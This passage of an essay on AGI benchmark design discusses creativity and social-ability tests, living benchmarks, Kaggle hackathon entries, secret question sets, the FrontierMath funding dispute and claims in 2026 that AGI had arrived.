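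Instructions are one of those differences. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier comparison of chatbots and people on the Alternative Uses Task, then gave people better instructions and more time. The chatbots' ideas were better on average both times. Their best ideas also beat people's under the original conditions, but that difference was no longer significant under the improved ones. The best idea is usually the one that matters, since a designer can discard the rest.

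Longer writing seems to favour people more. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had three models write haikus and film synopses, and people's texts combined more distant ideas than the models' did. Patel and colleagues also mention short stories by models that experts and automatic measures rated as fluent and stylistically complex, but less novel and surprising than human ones. None of these comparisons includes the best models of late 2026, which may write considerably better.

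### Good ideas that are all alike

People and models differ most clearly in how varied their answers are. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo 500 times for ten unrelated words, more than 90 percent of its lists contained "ocean". The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4 percent of lists.

Different companies' models have also come to give more similar answers. Patel and colleagues gave the Alternative Uses Task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured how far apart in meaning the answers from different companies' models were, on a scale where 0 means no measured difference. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 everyday requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

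Convergence between models doesn't show that they are becoming less creative, although Patel and colleagues suggest it does. Two models could both improve and arrive at the same good ideas. Newer models may also write longer lists, which might look more alike just because of their length, and Patel and colleagues leave checking this to future work. The convergence is still a concern for users. In another study that Patel and colleagues cite, writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced stories that were better and more creative, but also more similar to one another.

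Whether a lack of variety should lower a system's creativity score depends on what the system is supposed to match. The 500 lists from GPT-4-turbo came from one model, while the human lists came from thousands of people. One person who took the test 500 times, forgetting each attempt, would probably repeat a few favourite words too. A benchmark meant to test whether a system matches *a person* should therefore compare repeated answers from one system with repeated answers from one person. Comparing the system with a whole population is the right way to study what happens when millions of people get their ideas from the same model, and testers should report that result separately.

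### What do mathematical discoveries add?

Mathematics largely avoids the problem of judging quality, because a computer can check a proof in place of a panel of judges. When AI proves a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, the proof is also certainly new, so it meets the standard definition of a creative product.

It also counts against the common view that models are good at recombining existing knowledge but less able to produce transformative ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) describes models this way, and found that ideas from different models were heavily oriented towards digital technology. Even if a model's proof only recombines known techniques, so do most human proofs, and if a problem has been open for decades, the right combination can't have been obvious.

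However, people usually choose the problem, so such a proof is not evidence that AI can think of a question worth asking. It is also little evidence of creativity in other fields. A system that proves theorems might write a wedding speech full of clichés, and no program can check a speech the way it can check a proof.

The mathematical results don't show that creativity is a separate ability, and if anything they suggest it isn't. Burnell and colleagues would count these results as *knowledge discovery*, a part of problem solving that covers new hypotheses, experiments and solutions. Where people agree on what a good answer is, it is hard to say what a creative mathematician has beyond knowledge, reasoning and a willingness to try unusual approaches. A benchmark could measure that willingness by asking for a second proof of a known theorem, based on a different idea from the first. Mathematicians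 could judge whether the two proofs really differ, which is easier than judging how creative either one is.

### Separate abilities or mixtures of others?

Morris and colleagues list both social intelligence and creativity as properties that a benchmark should measure. Their best argument is that people value art and emotional understanding, and a benchmark built from school-like tests would leave both out. That is a good reason to test social intelligence and creativity, but it doesn't show that either is a distinct ability.

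Burnell and colleagues give social cognition its own heading and treat it as a composite of other faculties. They don't give creativity a heading, and they doubt testers can isolate it. They would instead test its components, including *cognitive flexibility*, which covers switching between ways of thinking and producing a wide variety of ideas.

Hendrycks and colleagues give neither social understanding nor creativity its own heading. They point out that theory-of-mind questions require general knowledge and reasoning, which they already test. For creativity, they have a concrete test. A system has 60 seconds to list uses for a pencil or ways to get a reluctant child to school, and it earns a point for each kind of fluency on which it matches a typical well-educated adult. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned four of the six points, and probably lost the other two on naming pictures and sketching.

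These tests are too easy for a machine, though. A language model can write far more than a person in a minute, so it can outscore people on quantity with mediocre ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues mention originality but don't specify how to weigh it against quantity. A fairer test would ask for the five best uses and give people as long as they want.

The case for treating creativity as a separate ability is stronger in models than one might expect, because most of their abilities improve together but novelty doesn't reliably improve with them. GPT-4-turbo did worse than the older GPT-4 on the ten-word task. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models and found that larger ones did better, but that the gains shrank as size increased. This may be partly because there is a limit to how far apart in meaning ten words can be.

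But a low score may reflect a model's default behaviour more than its ability. GPT-4's score rose when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues increased its *temperature*, the setting that makes its choice of words more random, and when they instructed it to vary the origins of the words. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training steers models towards safe, appropriate answers. If one sentence of instruction can make a model more original, testers should try several instructions before concluding that it lacks creativity. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) raised originality by changing the model's parameters, and found that divergent thinking and factual reasoning could not be separated in those parameters. That favours treating creativity as a mixture of abilities, at least in the models it examined.

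Correlations could help to decide. Suppose researchers give many people and models a story-writing task, an invention task and a reasoning test. Story scores and invention scores each correlate with reasoning at 0.7. The correlation between stories and inventions that remains after controlling for reasoning is

(r − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²),

where *r* is their ordinary correlation. If *r* is 0.5, only 0.02 remains, and "creativity" adds nothing to reasoning. If *r* is 0.7, 0.41 remains, and the two creative tasks share something else. It might be creativity, or it might be writing ability or the size of the model, so researchers would have to control for those as well. *AGC-Bench*, whose single creativity factor survived a control for reasoning, did only the first part of this. Researchers should also analyse people and models separately, because the answer may differ.

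The same analysis would work for social understanding, using negotiation and emotional support instead of stories and inventions. Training experiments could also provide good evidence of a shared social ability, if practice at negotiation made a system better at comforting people but no better at logic puzzles.

A designer who can't wait for these studies should give social understanding its own heading. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that a system can score high on written questions and still be weak at dealing with people, and combining social tests with reasoning would make that weakness even harder to see. The case for a creativity heading is weaker, because nobody has shown that producing a good story and producing a good proof draw on the same ability. Testers can instead rate originality in the writing, design and research tasks they already have, and report how much a system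 repeats itself on each task.

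## Should the authors publish a benchmark or only specify what it should measure?

A designer who has chosen which abilities to measure can stop there or go on to write the questions. The main lists differ in how far they go toward a finished benchmark.

| Group | What it published | How a system gets a result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | levels of AGI and a provisional list of abilities | somebody else has to build the tests |
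| Hendrycks and colleagues | task descriptions with examples and pass marks | anyone can grade the tasks by hand |
| Burnell and colleagues | a taxonomy and a testing protocol | testers write private tasks and give them to people and systems |
| ARC Prize | puzzles, games, software and scoring rules | ARC Prize runs the system on hidden tasks |
| OECD | nine scales with five levels each | panels of experts agree on a rating |

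### The living benchmark

Morris and colleagues leave the benchmark to others because, they say, the work is immensely complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. Another reason, which they don't mention, is that they work for Google DeepMind. If one company wrote the benchmark used to decide who has built AGI, its competitors would have good reason to distrust it.

They also suspect that open-ended and interactive tasks will resemble real work better than traditional tests do. People may have to judge the results, which makes such tasks hard to publish as a dataset with an answer key. Authors who insist on publishing a dataset will be tempted to leave these tasks out.

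Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", with a procedure for generating new tasks and agreeing on them. They don't describe the procedure, and designing one is hard, partly because it has to settle which tasks to include. According to Rojas, Humanity's First Exam launched with a three-week hackathon that offered $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it would give a misleading AGI benchmark. Suppose testers think of 1,000 new tasks, a system fails 30, and only those 30 go into the benchmark. The system scores zero, although it completed 97 percent of the testers' tasks. A fairer procedure would choose tasks for each heading before anybody knows how models do on them.

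Scores also have to stay comparable while the tasks change. If one system gets 70 percent on the 2026 edition and another gets 60 percent on the 2027 edition, the second system may be worse or the second edition may be harder. Psychologists handle this by repeating some old questions in every edition. If the first system got 75 percent of the repeated questions right and the second got 80 percent, the new edition is probably harder and the second system is probably better. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "benchmark stitching", links separate benchmarks in a similar way, using models that were tested on more than one of them. But the longer testers reuse a question, the more likely it is to leak.

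The human scores would also need updating, because people get better tools. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids is more informative than comparing it with one who doesn't.

No living benchmark of this kind had appeared by March 2026, more than two years after the first version of "Levels of AGI". Burnell and colleagues still considered the existing benchmarks insufficient at that point, partly because many of the good ones were fully public and developers could have trained on them. People can easily agree with a specification and then do nothing, since nobody has to act on it.

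### What the Kaggle hackathon produced

Together with the new framework, Google DeepMind announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues asked for tests of the five abilities where they saw the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to compete for $200,000 in prizes: two awards of $10,000 for each ability and four grand prizes of $25,000.

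One winner for executive functions was Turn Bench, which its co-designer describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that later produces them automatically. Halfway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to switch plans. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. An ordinary planning score would have recorded the loss without showing that the model had identified its error.

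The Battle Games are a simplified version of a *Pokémon* fight in which the player has to discover which creature beats which, and in some versions the answer changes partway through. The designer reports that five human testers found these games trivial, but five people are too few for a strong baseline. Even if all five won every game, that result would occur about one time in twenty if only 55 percent of people could do it. The designer also acknowledges a larger problem, that nothing yet links success at these games to success at real work and that the result may depend on how the prompt is worded.

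*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry for the same ability, in which the model assigns employees to shifts. A program generates schedules with 105 to 3,360 slots, and a standard solver finds the best possible answer, so the model gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 had a higher overall average than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude scored higher on the large schedules, 47.6 to 31.2.

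Testers can replace every question in this benchmark as often as they like, which is most of what a living benchmark needs. Replacing the questions prevents a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train the model on a million generated schedules of the same kind. The approach also works only where a computer can find the best answer, which rules out questions such as how to tell an employee about a night shift most kindly.

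nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had written another winning entry. The article promotes software products and offers no evidence for the charge. In any case, a badly written report can describe a good test. Data from people and models would show whether the test works, and a month is too short to collect much of that.

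The hackathon showed that outsiders can quickly produce promising test designs for abilities that had no tests. Turning those designs into a benchmark that meets DeepMind's own protocol costs more. If 2,000 people each spent ten hours on the tasks at $20 an hour, their pay alone would be $400,000, twice the prize money.

### What a finished benchmark adds

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition is not an automatic evaluation or a dataset. They consider this an advantage because the definition should outlast any fixed set of questions.

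The drawback is that graders may disagree, and their totals will differ most if one is consistently more lenient than the other. Suppose 20 of the 100 points in the AGI Score are borderline. If two graders each decide those points by tossing a coin, their totals will typically differ by only two or three points, because most of the differences cancel out. But if one grader awards every borderline point and the other awards none, their totals will differ by 20 points. Graders with a stake in the result, such as a developer and its critics, are likely to differ consistently like this. The authors could reduce the problem by publishing graded examples of borderline answers.

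With only a specification, researchers also can't test its assumptions. Burnell and colleagues expect a serious weakness in any faculty to show up in real work. A system that did terribly on attention tests but was an excellent office assistant would be evidence against that, but no one can identify such a system until someone builds good attention tests.

Publishing a finished benchmark lets other people find its mistakes. The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness was tedious, but it improved the measurement, and it was possible only because people had software to inspect and a number to argue about.

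A benchmark can also change what people work on. During its 2024 competition, ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and had heard from several large companies that had set up internal teams. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported that all four major AI labs were including ARC-AGI results in the documents they publish with their models. *From AGI to ASI* treats this as one purpose of benchmarks, since developers use them for "hill-climbing", or repeatedly changing a system and keeping whatever raises the score.

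ARC Prize wanted its benchmark to influence research. It set up the competition to attract new ideas, and contestants have to publish their methods to win money. Steering researchers towards a benchmark is useful if it measures something important that they had neglected, but it also makes the benchmark useful for less time. ARC Prize announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 would be the last year of official competition for a test released in March 2025. The designers of a general benchmark would face this problem with every ability they measure, and scores would probably improve first on the abilities whose tests are easiest to practise for.

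A specification gives only limited protection against this kind of training. Hendrycks and colleagues published example tasks, and a developer could have a model write thousands more like them. A system trained on those tasks would have practised the kinds of question the specification describes, even if it had never seen the test questions. A specification could avoid this problem completely only if it were too vague to build a test from.

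### Who holds the private questions?

Most proposals for protecting a benchmark involve secret questions. ARC Prize has a public set of puzzles for practice, a semi-private set and a private set. Chollet and colleagues explain that the standings during the 2025 competition came from the semi-private set, while the prizes depended on the private one. Contestants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

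Two hidden sets are better than one because contestants can learn from a leaderboard even if they never see the questions. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten each. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a program on a hidden set of 120 puzzles, and each version would solve half of such puzzles in the long run. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of the ten will score about 57 percent by luck. On a fresh set, that version will score about 50 percent. Real versions of one program tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it always inflates the team's best score.

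Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) go further and argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions should be the model for testing AI in general. Most of them work for Kaggle, which runs competitions, but they have a point. If every contestant meets new tasks at the same moment, nobody has had time to train on them. But a competition ranks only that month's contestants, and a benchmark for AGI also has to compare this year's systems with next year's, and with people.

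Someone has to write the secret questions and pay for them, and FrontierMath shows how this can go wrong. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. Epoch AI disclosed only after that report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

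No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had to take its word for it. Epoch AI responded by withholding the solutions to a further 50 problems. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. That doesn't show cheating either, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably had less computing time per problem. I think benchmark designers should publish the terms of access before the first score is released.

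Even an independent holder of the questions must usually send them to the developer's computers to test a commercial model, and the developer could record them there. Developers will hardly ever hand over the model instead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to keep both the questions and the model private. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains the arrangement. Two outside testers, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, ran unreleased prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside *enclaves*, sealed-off parts of a computer whose contents the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The testers never saw the model's weights, and DeepMind never saw the prompts or the answers.

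This pilot used a small and fairly old model, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the testers still had to trust that the enclaves were secure. But the pilot removes the usual excuse that testers can't keep questions secret from the company whose model they are testing.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting bad questions. The audit of physics benchmarks found flaws in every one, and there is no reason to think that secret answer keys are better. The best compromise seems to be to publish the abilities, the method for writing tasks, retired questions, the human results and the scoring rule, and to keep only the live questions secret. An independent auditor should then inspect the live questions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

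### Tests of dangerous abilities

Some abilities are dangerous if misused. For example, a system that can explain a vaccine persuasively can probably also sell a fraudulent investment. Morris and colleagues name deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry as dangerous abilities, but they lean towards testing them because most such skills also have good uses.

There is also a safety argument for including them. Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which a system acquires skills, such as becoming very good at chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. A cognitive profile could reveal that combination, but only if testers measured both skills. They also suggest including tasks matched to the danger levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties precautions to what a model can do. Benchmark results would then help determine which precautions to take.

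The tests needn't do any harm if the system works in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the outside world. But someone could still use a public benchmark to train a system to be better at deception or biochemistry. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this danger and leave it to further research.

The difference between a specification and a benchmark matters most for dangerous abilities. A fraudster learns nothing new from seeing "persuasion" on a list, but a thousand biochemistry problems with worked solutions could really help someone who wants to do harm. The list should therefore name the dangerous abilities openly, while a small number of vetted testers hold the questions. Whether to publish exact scores is a harder decision, because criminals could also use high scores to choose a model.

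### What could anyone conclude in September 2026?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold, so it compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

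Astra had no results on many of those tests. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for. OpenAI's own figures for Astra ranged from 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Neither figure shows how close Astra is to a person, since people might score far above or far below 41.4 percent on the same tasks.

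The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof shows a lot about what OpenAI can build and much less about the system that Huang and Brockman were discussing.

"Levels of AGI" at least lets a reader ask Huang the right question, which is what level of AGI he meant. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs, and Morris and colleagues accommodated their view under "Emerging AGI". In that sense, AGI had arrived three years before Huang spoke. Most other definitions fit "Competent AGI" better, and the ontology doesn't settle whether any system has reached that level. A sceptic can point to the spatial questions on which Astra did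 far worse than people, and a supporter can reply that a Competent AGI needs to match skilled adults on only "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues concede that an unambiguous classification would require a standardised benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 gave much stronger evidence on a much narrower question, whether Astra could learn unfamiliar games. An independent organisation had tested Astra on hidden games, so this ability was no longer in serious doubt.

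The OECD's ratings didn't help, because they described the systems of November 2024. Expert panels can judge abilities for which no good test exists, but they can't reconvene every time a company releases a model. If anyone had carried out DeepMind's protocol, it would have given the most informative answer, a profile comparing Astra with a representative sample of adults.

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had drawn up before Astra existed. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Because two people who disagreed about AI had committed to this standard in advance, neither could change it after seeing the results, though the tasks and the threshold of eight are debatable. "Levels of AGI" would be more useful if it had also set in advance the share of tasks that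 a system must pass.

Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI requires a score of 100 percent, so one clear failure would refute Huang's claim, while confirming it would take a long series of tests. The instructions for the story-recall test had been public for eleven months by the day of the announcement. A tester could have started the test that day and had the result two days later, with little more than access to the model.
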